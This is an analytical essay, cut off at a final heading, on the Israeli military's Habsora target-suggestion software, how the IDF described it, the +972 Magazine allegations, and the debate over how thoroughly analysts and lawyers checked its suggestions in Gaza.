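# What the Israeli military has said about Habsora (the Gospel) and how it answered the +972 Magazine report

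## The Targets Directorate and the IDF's statement of 2 November 2023

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", is software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) uses to find buildings and other physical objects to attack. It combines intelligence from many sources and suggests objects to an analyst, who decides whether they qualify as targets. In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, Brumfiel (2023) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence branch, developed it. The IDF (2024) says it first used Habsora operationally in 2021, when Israel fought Hamas and other groups in Gaza for eleven days in what it calls Operation Guardian of the Walls. It used the software much more heavily in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel of 7 October 2023.

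On 2 November 2023, almost four weeks into the war, the IDF Spokesperson, the military's official press office, published a short statement about Habsora. A senior intelligence officer also briefed Israeli reporters on the unit that uses it. The foreign press paid little attention until 30 November, when +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, presented the statement alongside testimony from intelligence personnel. The statement is a useful record of how the IDF described Habsora when it was proud of the system and did not yet have to answer the article's accusation.

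### Why the IDF set up a unit to find targets

In the 2010s the IDF prepared for fighting in Gaza by building a target bank, a store of approved targets to attack later. These were usually command centres, observation posts and places where armed groups made or kept weapons. Once fighting began, the bank shrank quickly. The Jerusalem Post, in *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), reported that this happened because the IDF hit most of the valuable targets in the early days, and because Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, moved people and weapons out of their hiding places. Intelligence personnel told +972 Magazine that in 2014 the air force made 100 to 200 strikes a day and had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks.

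Aviv Kochavi made fixing the shortage of targets a priority when he became chief of staff, and ordered the creation of the Targets Directorate. Its targets centre dates from March 2019, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022). Israel National News, which covered the inauguration, described the directorate as a focal point for all the units that look for targets, meant to help them find targets faster. The directorate was also to use the intelligence branch's data science and machine learning for this work for the first time. The centre gave priority to Gaza. Tamir Hayman, then head of Military Intelligence, promised that "along with the quantity, our job is to not disappoint in quality".

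In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, an interview from the summer of 2023, Kochavi said that hundreds of officers and soldiers work in the directorate. Bob (2023), in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters*, put their average age at 24 or 25 and noted that they complete a three-month course in targeting. He wrote that they could confirm a new target in three minutes, a job that used to take 24 hours. By March 2026, according to Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, each team drew analysts from several intelligence units and handled one category of target. The Jerusalem Post described a further check of targets in the bank, close to the time of the strike, to confirm that the military object is still there and that no civilians have since moved into the line of fire.

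Whether an object may enter the bank is a legal question, and a few terms recur in the IDF's writing on the subject. Distinction is the rule that a military may aim attacks only at military objectives and fighters, never at civilians. Under the definition the IDF gives its analysts, a building is a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Collateral damage means the civilian deaths, injuries and destruction that an attacker expects from a strike on a military target. Proportionality forbids a strike if the collateral damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that an attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm.

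### What the IDF said on 2 November

The IDF published its statement in Hebrew, and English readers know it from translated extracts in NPR, +972 and the trade site Defense Mirror, which differ in places. Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* (2023) called the statement perhaps the first official acknowledgement of such a system. That probably overstates its novelty, because Brumfiel noted that Habsora had won an innovation award in 2020, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found a 2020 article on the IDF's website about a tool that closely resembles Habsora.

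The IDF's statement said that Habsora "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in +972 Magazine's translation. Taken alone, "produce targets" suggests that the software's output is already a target. In its 2024 paper, the IDF said that its tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". The two statements are compatible, since people can use automatic tools to produce targets without the tools doing so unaided. But because the IDF itself used the word "produce", readers in 2023 had some reason to conclude that the machine makes the targets.

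The IDF said that Habsora extracts up-to-date intelligence and, in Defense Mirror's version of the post, "produces a recommendation for the researcher", meaning an intelligence analyst. Brumfiel, summarising the same post, wrote that the analyst then decides whether to pass the target on to soldiers in the field. Neither account includes a second officer approving the analyst's decision, a step the IDF described in 2024.

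In the statement, an official whom the IDF did not name also said the targets were for precise attacks on "infrastructures associated with Hamas", with "great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to those not involved", as Brumfiel quotes it. +972 gives the last phrase as "minimal damage to non-combatants". "Associated with Hamas" is looser than the legal test, because Hamas governed Gaza and an office could be connected with the movement without contributing to its military action. As quoted, the official gave no figure for the harm and did not say what counted as "minimal".

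It is also not obvious how software of this kind would limit the harm. Schmitt wrote for the Lieber Institute that Habsora does not estimate collateral damage, and that this is done at a later stage of planning. Better data can reduce mistakes about what a building is, which protects people in buildings that an analyst would otherwise have misidentified, but it does little for a family living above a weapons store that the analyst has identified correctly.

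Finally, the IDF said the directorate can send targets to the air force and the navy, and directly to ground commanders through an app called Pillar of Fire on their military phones. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, an account of the directorate's work from the same days, lists the artillery as another recipient and describes a second app that assigns a bomb, missile or shell to each target. In one example it gives, a sensor picked up an anti-tank squad taking aim at Israeli soldiers, the target bank's staff turned more intelligence sources on the squad, and within six minutes they had assigned a fighter jet, which killed it. The IDF counted both a squad found this way and a building suggested by Habsora as "targets", so its totals do not measure Habsora's output.

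### The "complete match"

In the statement, the IDF said its goal was "a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person", referring to the analyst.

This could describe a test of accuracy, in which an analyst identifies a target from the intelligence, the software makes its recommendation separately, and the developers count each mismatch as the software's error. Engineers often evaluate software against human judgement in this way. The phrase could equally describe an expectation about the analyst. On that reading, the analyst sees the recommendation first, and the organisation wants the analyst to agree because a mismatch would mean losing a target.

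Both arrangements can produce the same agreement rate. If analysts confirmed 98 of every 100 suggestions, the software could be excellent, or the analysts could be approving nearly everything. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether the analysts reached their own view before seeing the suggestion, and what happened to the suggestions they rejected.

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes American–Israeli military cooperation, reviewed the 2021 operation and found, Brumfiel reported, that the IDF had not collected data on the candidate targets its analysts rejected. This biased the software's training, because it had plenty of examples of targets to learn from but lacked examples of things an analyst had judged not to be targets. It is also hard to see how anyone could have worked out a match rate without records of the rejected candidates.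 Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president, said he hoped the IDF had since fixed the problem.

The word "goal" fits a test of accuracy better, because developers set goals for software they are still improving. The order of events in the sentence fits the expectation of agreement, because the analyst receives the recommendation before making the identification. Whoever drafted the line probably meant it as a boast about quality, but agreement from an analyst who has already seen the answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Even independent agreement would show only that person and software draw the same conclusion from the same intelligence, which may be out of date.

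### The figures for 2021

The best-known number comes from Kochavi, who told Ynetnews that after the IDF activated "this machine" in May 2021, it generated 100 new targets every day, whereas the IDF had once produced 50 a year in Gaza. The IDF attacked half of the new targets. By "machine" he meant the whole directorate, people and software together. Other estimates of the gain in speed are far lower, including one by Tal Mimran, a law lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government.

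| Source | Old rate | New rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, 2022, in JNS | A year's targets in a year | The same number in "a month or two" | 6 to 12 times |
| The Jerusalem Post, 2023 | 10 in 10 days | About 100 in 10 days | 10 times |
| Mimran, 2023, in Brumfiel | 50 to 100 in 300 days, by 20 officers | About 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 times |
| Kochavi, 2023, in Ynetnews | 50 a year | 100 a day | 730 times |

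The figures differ partly because the speakers compared different things. Kochavi's 730-fold gain compares days of war with years that were mostly quiet. In wartime, fighters come out to fire rockets and commanders move to new headquarters, so there are more targets to find, with or without artificial intelligence. The Times of Israel quoted the intelligence officer at the November briefing making much the same point, that in war the enemy "behaves differently and creates new opportunities". The tenfold gain in the Jerusalem Post is more reliable because it compares like with like.

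Kochavi's figure is also hard to reconcile with what intelligence personnel told +972. If the directorate had found 100 new targets a day throughout the operation, it would have found about a thousand, and about five hundred would not have been attacked. But the sources recalled that after ten days in 2021, the air force again had no targets of military value. The IDF may have switched the system on late, or many of the unused targets may not have been worth bombing.

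In February 2023 Colonel Yoav, a Unit 8200 officer, gave a much smaller figure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, he said that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" in the whole operation. Brumfiel attributed roughly 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021 to Habsora, apparently by mistake. Yoav described a method that starts from a known group, works out its members' close personal connections and ranks the results, and Ynetnews reported from the same speech that the tool locates "dangerous individuals". The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) likewise credits the 200 to a system that identified the leaders of missile units. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender, a separate IDF database about people, or something built on the same technology. The 200 therefore does not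 refute Kochavi's figure, which was for a whole directorate, and is not evidence of how many targets Habsora suggested.

### The figures for November 2023

Reports differ on whether the IDF had struck 11,000 or 12,000 targets because it gave both figures, a day apart. On 1 November it announced more than 11,000, as AFP reported in *Hit 11,000 Gaza 'terror targets' since start of war, says Israeli army* (2023). The next day its spokesman gave about 12,000, according to *Operation Iron Swords* (2023) by the Meir Amit Center, an Israeli research institute. The Jerusalem Post printed the lower number in its story on the briefing, and the Times of Israel printed the higher. The 12,000 figure counts targets struck, although Ynetnews described them as "identified" in its headline. The article's own text says the IDF struck them, as does the air force announcement quoted in Defense Mirror's *Over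 12 000 Targets in Gaza Attacked IDF*.

It is much less clear how many of those targets came from the directorate. The Times of Israel reported 1,200 new targets since the start of the ground offensive on 27 October, or about 200 a day. Ynetnews gave an average of 150 a day, which comes to some 4,000 since 7 October, and wrote that the directorate had tripled a list of "several thousand".

The Jerusalem Post reported that the IDF found and struck in real time 90% of the targets hit through the joint work of the software and hundreds of intelligence staff. This figure does not measure accuracy. If it applied to all 11,000 targets, the directorate would have been finding nearly 370 a day, more than twice the Ynetnews average. Either the 90% refers to a smaller group of strikes or one of the figures is wrong.

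A later official count adds to the puzzle. The IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024), accurate to 2 April 2024, lists about 32,000 targets struck from the air in Gaza. It also says that the target centre marked just over 3,600 targets "as potential threats" during the war, or about 20 a day, on top of those marked earlier. At the rate Ynetnews reported, the directorate would have passed 3,600 by the end of October 2023. The IDF did not explain what "potential threats" covers, and it may be a narrow category. If it is not, the centre's wartime work accounts for roughly one in nine of the targets struck from the air, and both the IDF's admirers and its critics have overrated the target factory.

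Speed may also have changed which targets were worth looking for. The Jerusalem Post gave the example of a vague report that a low-level Hamas member could be found near a small "green and orange wall". In earlier years nobody would have spent staff time on him while senior commanders were still at large, but now the unit could look for him while continuing its other searches. Two people familiar with the operation later told The Washington Post that the IDF used Habsora to refill the target bank quickly and so keep the campaign going. By 10 November the IDF Spokesperson had counted 15,000 targets in 35 days, ten times the total for the whole 2021 operation. At the end of that month, +972 Magazine asked why the military had still not run out of targets, and suggested that the statement of 2 November explained it.

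## The +972 report and the IDF's reply in November 2023

In the +972 Magazine article, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote that the IDF had widened the range of buildings it was willing to bomb and relaxed its limits on civilian deaths, while Habsora generated more potential targets than ever. A former intelligence officer described what the software made possible as a "mass assassination factory." The magazine printed two replies from the IDF Spokesperson, neither of which mentions Habsora.

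### What the report rests on

Abraham interviewed seven anonymous current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of them from the air force. In *Mass Assassination Factory*, an interview with the American news programme Democracy Now!, he said all seven had taken part in bombing campaigns in Gaza, either in the current war or in 2014, 2021 or 2022. His report also drew on testimony from Palestinians, casualty data and official Israeli statements, including the one of 2 November.

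Someone who has prepared target files can describe what they contain, but is poorly placed to say how often something happened in a campaign against more than 15,000 targets, most of which that person never saw. The sources' dates of service also matter. Abraham told Democracy Now! that his knowledge was partial, and that he had not spoken to anyone who had bombed, in this war, the high-rises and public buildings that the IDF calls power targets. For some of the quotations about Habsora, including the one about the factory, +972 did not say whether the speaker had served after 7 October.

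The sources' motives are less of a reason to doubt their accounts than they might seem. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *+972 and Local Call* reports that Abraham described two types of source at a conference in April 2025. Some were whistleblowers who believed they had taken part in crimes. Others thought everything the military did in this war was justified and talked openly because they saw nothing to hide. A whistleblower might exaggerate, but a supporter of the policy has little reason to make it sound worse than it is, so a practice that both describe is more likely to be real. However, Abraham was speaking about his wartime reporting in general and did not say how many of the seven sources were of each type.

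The military censor also had to approve the text, so the article may leave out things that Abraham knew. The censor's job is to protect secrets, so its approval does not mean that the IDF accepted the published article as accurate. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, said at the same conference that the censor blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700 others. He was more worried about the stories that journalists never start because they expect the censor to stop them.

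### Homes, target files and the number of strikes

According to the sources, the targets Habsora recommends include the private homes of people suspected of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Most senior Hamas figures go into the tunnels when a war starts, so the people still at home are mostly junior. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that the IDF did not regularly mark such homes in his time, but that he understood it could now mark the home of a Hamas military operative of any rank. Israel put Hamas's membership at about 30,000. The sources also said that no military activity took place in most of these homes, and that the IDF struck when the operative came in, when his family was likely to be there too.

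According to United Nations data, at least 312 families in Gaza had lost ten or more members by 11 November, compared with 20 families in the whole of the 2014 war. These figures are consistent with a policy of bombing homes, but they do not show who the IDF was targeting in each home. +972 had no data on how many operatives these strikes killed. It cited a bombing in the Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood on 10 October that killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time.

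Five of the sources said that the target file for a private home records how many civilians an attack is likely to kill, and that a general directive could then authorise every strike expected to kill no more than a set number. One source said that the number of civilian deaths the IDF would accept in an attack on a senior Hamas official had risen from dozens to hundreds. The proportionality rule requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm, which means estimating it, so the estimate is not damning in itself. But if the sources are right, the IDF could not plausibly describe most deaths in these homes as unforeseen.

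The evidence that Habsora explains the number of strikes is weaker. +972 gave the widespread use of the software as one reason for the large number of targets, citing the IDF's statement of 2 November. That statement confirms that the IDF used Habsora and valued its speed, but does not give the share of targets that came from it. One source who had worked in the Targets Directorate said that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist and felt that their superiors judged them by how many they produced. Abraham, citing the army's sources, told Democracy Now! that the directorate had created 12,000 targets with AI tools in this war. The IDF had given the same number on 2 November for all the targets it had struck, and Abraham did not say whether the figures were related.

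The article's other allegations also offer a rival explanation for the increase in targets. If any operative's home and any tower containing a Hamas office count as targets, the number rises steeply even if analysts find them all by hand. Software would then speed up a search that looser rules had already made much easier. Abraham blamed both the software and the looser rules, but his evidence does not show how much each contributed.

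### Power targets

"Power targets" is a translation of *matarot otzem*, which the sources described as the IDF's term for residential towers in city centres and for public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. The IDF Spokesperson used the term publicly on 11 October 2023, saying that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the war, almost half, were power targets. Israel struck nine power targets in the whole of the 2021 operation.

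The jump from nine to 1,329 may partly reflect a change in what the IDF counted. The IDF said it had hit 312 power targets in Al-Furqan, a single neighbourhood of Gaza City that is unlikely to have had that many high-rises. It was probably using the term more broadly than it had in 2021. The sources who explained the purpose of these strikes had worked on them in earlier operations, so their explanation may not hold for everything the IDF counted in 2023.

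Three of them said the purpose was to put "civil pressure" on Hamas by shocking the population. One recalled instructions to look for high-rises where half a floor could be attributed to Hamas. Another said there would always be such a floor, but it rarely justified bringing down a whole building. A third said that in some cases in 2021, a more accurate weapon could have hit only the floor.

Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that every October attack had a legitimate military target, but added that the air force had struck whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". His assurance and the sources' account can both be true. A Hamas office may give the IDF a lawful reason to attack part of a building, even if the people who chose the building did so mainly for the effect of its collapse. The target files would not show whether that was the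 main motive because, according to the sources, they contain the lawful reason.

Older official statements give the sources some support. Israel destroyed four multi-storey buildings in the last four days of the 2014 war, and its security establishment said the attacks were meant to show the people of Gaza that "nothing is immune anymore" and to push Hamas towards a ceasefire. An air force officer said similar strikes in 2018 had "a very significant effect on the other side", and stressed that the military had emptied the buildings first and killed nobody.

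The sources recalled a procedure in which an evacuation took two to three hours. The IDF phoned the residents, fired small warning missiles and used drone footage to check that people were leaving. Staff who prepared these targets always assumed that no civilians would be killed. In the current war, +972 found at least two residential high-rises that Israel had bombed without warning, which +972 assumed were power targets.

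The Al-Taj building in Gaza City, which collapsed on its residents on 25 October, shows why that assumption is risky. Airwars, which investigates civilian harm in war, put the death toll there and in the surrounding area at 101 or more, including 44 children. It noted that the IDF had published a video of what it called strikes on a "Hamas terror tunnel". The sources treated tunnels as a separate category of target and said that bombing them could bring down the homes above. If the IDF's description is correct, Al-Taj is evidence of how many civilians the IDF would put at risk to destroy a tunnel, but is of little use as evidence about power targets.

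### The two replies

In one reply, the Spokesperson said the IDF "is committed to international law and acts according to it", and that it attacks military targets and does not attack civilians. In the rest of the reply, the Spokesperson accused Hamas of placing its operatives and military assets among civilians, using the population as a human shield, and fighting from hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities.

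The other reply came after +972 and Local Call had asked about specific attacks. According to +972, the Spokesperson did not address those questions and spoke in general terms about warnings. The Spokesperson said the IDF had warned people in various ways and, "when the circumstances allowed it", had phoned people in or near a target individually. The Spokesperson cited more than 25,000 live conversations, as well as millions of recorded calls, text messages and leaflets, and added that the IDF works to reduce harm to civilians as much as possible.

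These replies are easier to judge when sorted into three kinds. An acknowledgement confirms some or all of the allegation. A general assurance describes an organisation's rules, values or usual practice, and may be true whether or not the allegation is. A specific denial rejects a particular claim of fact, so a document or witness could later prove the denial false.

| Allegation | What the two replies offer | Kind of answer |
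|---|---|---|
| The IDF bombs the homes of junior operatives on a large scale | It attacks military targets, not civilians | General assurance |
| It hits power targets mainly to put pressure on civilians | The same | General assurance, close to a denial |
| It bombed high-rises without warning | It gave warnings when circumstances allowed, with a total for calls | General assurance |
| It relaxed its limits on civilian deaths | It works to reduce harm as much as possible | General assurance |
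| Target files state how many civilians will probably die | Nothing | None |
| Habsora explains the number of targets | Nothing | None |
| People spend little time checking each target | Nothing | None |

The IDF came closest to a specific denial when it said that it "does not attack civilians". In the law of war, attacking civilians means aiming at them. An officer who bombs a house to kill one Hamas member, expecting the man's family to die too, can sincerely say that he attacked a military target. The sources described strikes of this sort, so the statement does not contradict them. It conflicts with their claim that the real purpose of hitting power targets was to harm civilians, but the Spokesperson did not mention that claim or the buildings.

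The number of phone calls is the most concrete detail in either reply, but it doesn't show how many strikes followed a warning, because one tower block might account for dozens of calls and a rocket launcher for none. Warnings also make little sense for strikes on operatives' homes, since a call that saved the family would let the operative escape too. Tishler had already acknowledged a change in policy more plainly than the Spokesperson did in anything sent to +972, telling reporters that the air force no longer used "roof knocking", a small first strike that warns residents to leave, "where there is an enemy".

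The sources largely agreed with the Spokesperson about Hamas. They said that in many cases it deliberately endangers civilians and tries to forcibly prevent them from evacuating, and that it knowingly exploited the population above ground when it designed its tunnels. Two of them said Hamas leaders understand that they gain legitimacy when Israel kills civilians. These practices help explain why strikes on tunnels and firing positions kill so many bystanders, but are a much weaker explanation for the deaths in homes where, the same sources said, nobody was fighting. One source compared those strikes to Palestinian militants bombing the family homes of Israeli soldiers on weekend leave.

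### What the IDF left unanswered

A press office can leave an allegation unanswered without admitting it. +972 did not publish its questions, so readers cannot tell whether it asked the Spokesperson about Habsora or the target files. The magazine may also have shortened the replies. The Spokesperson may have preferred not to argue over details with a magazine openly critical of the war.

Secrecy is a good reason for part of the IDF's silence. If Hamas knew how many expected civilian deaths would make the IDF call off a strike, it could keep that many people around a commander. Secrecy is a weaker reason for not discussing Habsora, which the IDF had publicised four weeks earlier, or the approval by a second officer, which it described publicly in 2024. The censor had also let +972 print the claims about Habsora and the target files, although an enemy would learn more from an official confirmation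 than from an anonymous claim.

The IDF gave no fuller reply in other coverage. The article's Arabic translation, Abraham's *من خلال القصف الجوي بلا قيود واستخدام نظام الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), contains the same two statements. When Brumfiel reported on Habsora for NPR two weeks later, the IDF did not directly answer NPR's questions about it. Brumfiel also wrote that NPR had not independently verified +972's claims.

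ACRI, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, learned a little more through a freedom of information request for everything about Habsora that the authorities could make public. On 18 February 2024, less than three months after the article, it received a partial answer that included a description of what the system provides to the analyst. ACRI separately asked the Chief Military Prosecutor to urgently examine whether the system was compatible with the IDF's legal obligations, and whether biases in it might lead to attacks on the wrong targets.

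## Human review: the IDF's procedure and the sources' description

The IDF gave its fullest account of how people check Habsora's suggestions in a paper on data technologies in intelligence work, published on its website on 18 June 2024. The paper also covers Lavender, which +972 Magazine had reported on by then. The IDF last updated the page on 19 October 2026 without marking what it had changed, so any particular sentence may not date from 2024. The outline of the procedure predates the update, because Schmitt described the same steps for the Lieber Institute ten days after the paper first appeared.

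### From suggestion to strike

Habsora works on intelligence the IDF already holds, such as satellite images, intercepted communications, informants' reports and captured documents. According to the IDF, analysts have assessed and categorised this material beforehand. The software combines it and suggests that an analyst look more closely at objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". In the April 2024 article *Expedient or Reckless*, the war crimes researcher Elliott imagines a set of reports about one militant, from satellites, phones and human sources, in which the same location recurs. Habsora would point the analyst to that location, which Elliott thinks would probably be the man's family home.

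The analyst must then examine the basis of the suggestion independently and decide whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer has to approve that decision. Other people then plan the attack with operational and legal advice, and an operational commander decides whether to carry it out. The IDF stresses that the intelligence officers who identify a target do not decide whether to strike it.

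Under the rule, the analyst looks at the sources behind the suggestion, and at other information only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could therefore confirm a suggestion using only the material that produced it. That would catch the software's misreading of an intercepted call, but not a call that was itself misleading or out of date. Three people familiar with the target bank told The Washington Post that analysts used to need at least two independent sources. The IDF's paper mentions no minimum. The IDF's standard operating procedure for intelligence may set one, but it is not public. Schmitt inferred from American practice that it probably requires particular forms of verification for some targets.

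The IDF also says that analysts cannot rely solely on a suggestion and must explore it "thoroughly". Under this rule, an analyst cannot forward Habsora's output without checking it. The IDF has not published the procedure that sets how much more an analyst must do, and it does not say how long a review typically takes or how many suggestions its analysts reject.

### The claim the IDF called "completely false"

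The IDF writes that media reports have accused it of using artificial intelligence "to autonomously select strike targets", and of using the two tools to strike targets in breach of international law. It calls both claims "completely false". The Spokesperson did not offer such a specific denial about autonomy in November 2023, but +972 had not quite made the claim that the IDF was denying.

+972 Magazine wrote that Habsora can "generate" targets "almost automatically". In the same article, a former intelligence officer said that a human eye "will go over the targets before each attack", though it "need not spend a lot of time on them". Even the source who said "we prepare the targets automatically" was describing people working from a checklist. The IDF does not name the reports it is answering, and other outlets may have put the accusation more crudely. The later +972 article on Lavender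 came closer to that accusation, with sources saying that staff treated the output "as if it were a human decision".

The IDF and the sources agree that a person approves each target but disagree about how meaningful that approval is. If analysts approved every suggestion after a glance, the software would in effect be choosing the targets, and the IDF could still truthfully say that the software was not choosing them autonomously.

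The IDF also changed its wording, from tools that "produce targets" in November 2023 to tools that cannot "select or generate targets on their own". The Washington Times (2024) used a slightly different English translation with the same verb, so "produce" is unlikely to be specific to +972's translation. In the paper, the IDF also emphasizes accuracy and gives no rate of output. The most likely reason for the change is that the IDF was announcing an achievement in 2023 and responding to an accusation in 2024.

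Some of the people who built the system had described its purpose more bluntly than the IDF did. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, argued in an earlier book that artificial intelligence could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in forming targets, according to The Washington Post. A former military official described the idea as training software "to imitate the work of the targeting officer". These descriptions fit poorly with the IDF's assurance that its tools support analysts and do not replace them. But the book, published under a pen name, was not a military order. The slowest part of an analyst's work may also have been finding candidates, which software can speed up without shortening the check that follows.

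### How long the checks took

The source who described the Targets Directorate's checklist also told +972 that "there is no time to delve deep into the target". The pressure to produce targets is more worrying than the use of a checklist, since a good checklist stops a tired person from skipping a step. An analyst who spends an afternoon establishing that a building is not a target has done the job well but adds nothing to the number of targets produced.

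Human Rights Watch warned that people tend to over-rely on digital tools when under pressure to generate many targets quickly. It cited research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Schmitt points out that experienced officers often trust their own judgement over a machine's. Commanders in particular dislike giving up control. Both tendencies are real, but an analyst in a unit that rewards productivity has less reason to overrule the machine.

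Human review matters even more because of how Habsora probably learns. Human Rights Watch thinks the software likely uses "positive unlabeled learning", though the organization has less information about Habsora than about Lavender. A developer gives such a system examples of known targets and a large set of unlabelled data, and the system searches that data for things that resemble the examples. Some of what it finds will only look like a target, and the analyst is the first person who can notice.

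The best evidence on timing comes from The Washington Post, which reported in December 2024 that about 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock in the early days of the war, and that vetting a recommendation from Habsora or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, Bob had also reported a figure of three minutes, as a sign of the directorate's efficiency. The Post did not say how often a check was that short, or give separate times for buildings and people.

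Three minutes may be enough to review some objects. The IDF trained an image recognition tool to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. Finding such a site by hand could take a week, but once the software has flagged the photograph, an analyst may be able to judge it quickly. A private home is much harder to judge because the analyst has to establish who lives there, whether that person is a fighter and whether the information is current. This seems hard to do properly in three minutes unless most of the work is already in the file.

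### Dividing targets by people

Target counts alone are not enough to determine whether a thorough review was possible, though critics often argue from them that it was not. The Times of Israel's figure of 1,200 new targets in about six days comes to 200 a day. If 200 people reviewed them, each would have had a manageable one target a day to examine. But nobody outside the IDF knows how many people did this work or how many suggestions they had to read to arrive at 200 targets, and the time available for each review depends heavily on both.

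| Reviewers (assumed) | Hours of review each per day (assumed) | Suggestions per day | Time per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 200, all accepted | 8 hours |
| 50 | 8 | 200, all accepted | 2 hours |
| 50 | 8 | 2,000, nine in ten rejected | 12 minutes |
| 50 | 2 | 2,000, nine in ten rejected | 3 minutes |

The same official output is consistent with analysts spending a full working day on each suggestion or only three minutes. A longer average does not always indicate more careful review. In the last two cases, analysts reject nine in ten suggestions, which might indicate serious filtering, while in the first they spend a full day on each and reject none. The calculation also assumes that all 200 targets came from Habsora, but Schmitt expects that the IDF found many targets by traditional methods.

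Elliott made a similar calculation for the lawyers. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in roughly the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimated that the command responsible for Gaza had at most 50 lawyers. After allowing for shifts, other duties and late mobilisation, Elliott estimated that perhaps ten were on duty at a time, which gives each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. Elliott found it implausible that lawyers in a country in shock could sustain a diligent review at this pace, and concluded that the IDF had "obviously skipped" important steps.

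"Obviously" is too strong, because Elliott conceded that the IDF had probably validated some of these targets before the war, and a lawyer needs less time to confirm an old file than to read a new one. Cox, a former military lawyer, commented under the article that a lawyer need not review every file. Cox had reviewed thousands, sometimes averting civilian deaths, but regarded reviewing every file as a best practice that is not always feasible in large-scale fighting. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October, so few of the first week's targets can have been urgent enough to excuse a shortened process. That is a fair point about urgency, but it does not establish which checks the IDF left out.

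Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who has interviewed soldiers and commanders about Unit 8200's use of artificial intelligence, told The Washington Post that the IDF was hitting about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing, a pace he called "astonishing". That rate, 120 an hour, can only have been a peak, because the IDF's total for the first 35 days averages about 18 an hour. Even at the peak, the rate of bombing was not the rate at which people were checking new targets, because the air force could draw on a bank of targets that analysts had built up over years.

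### Incrimination and the target room

The Israeli military calls the intelligence and legal process that turns an object into an approved target "incrimination". Coordinates from Habsora have not yet gone through this process. If the software produces coordinates faster than people can review them, either a backlog builds up or the checks get shorter. A military running out of targets will be tempted to shorten the checks.

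The main published defence is that critics have mistaken the first step of incrimination for the whole process. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, wrote that Habsora and Lavender are used early in a target's "life cycle", and that the intelligence officer's decision then goes to a target room, where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review it and sometimes reject it. Another writer had argued that staff who cannot "delve deep" can hardly be taking proper precautions. Mimran and Dahan answered that reviewers at the later stages check the facts as well as the law.

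This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a quick first check is the only one. It is less reassuring if the target room works from the file the analyst prepared. A lawyer can decide whether destroying a militant's house would be lawful, but may have no independent way to know that the militant moved out last month. Mimran and Dahan do not explain how the later reviewers check such facts, and they base their answer on what they call the IDF's "formal" stance.

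They are also more cautious than the defence makes them sound. They urge that a second authority's approval and review in the target room should happen "without exceptions", which suggests that this was not already certain. In an earlier article for the Lieber Institute, Mimran and three co-authors called the "mass assassination factory" description a product of misunderstanding, but accepted that the speed and volume of decisions strain human capacity and that automation bias is hard to avoid in heavy fighting. Mimran later told The Washington Post that the tools are a "game-changer" for pace, but he did not think they were one for quality.

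The IDF's own descriptions leave the lawyers' role uncertain. According to Mimran and Dahan, the IDF says that operational, legal and intelligence authorities each examine and approve a target that Habsora has suggested. In the paper, the IDF names two approvers, an intelligence officer and a commander, and says the commander weighs legal considerations among other things. Five people told The Washington Post that, before the war, a senior officer and a military lawyer both had to validate a target before it entered the bank. The IDF may still require this, but it does not commit to doing so in the paper.

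In *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Noah Sylvia questioned whether Habsora could have done what the press attributed to it. A true target generator would need to take in many formats of data, weigh the reliability of each item, assemble a usable target and, according to some reports, estimate civilian deaths. Sylvia thought it more likely that the software marked areas of interest and that people created the targets. Commanders would want several people to cross-check the results, which would offset some of the time saved.

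That is close to the procedure the IDF later published, but by mid-2024 Sylvia had become less confident of it. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he wrote that later reporting, especially on Lavender, had "challenged many assumptions". He thought the number of targets struck, which Brumfiel had put at more than 22,000 by mid-December 2023, seemed to support the argument that people were not fully creating each target, or at least not analysing each one thoroughly. He also doubted that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike, though he had earlier written that lawyers must sign off on all of them. However, the number of strikes is weak evidence for the reasons the table illustrates, and the reporting that made him less confident was mostly about people, not buildings. Sylvia (2025) repeated that the IDF had used the technology to expand and speed up its targeting,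 but acknowledged that the military had still not let outsiders examine the systems.

### What The Washington Post found

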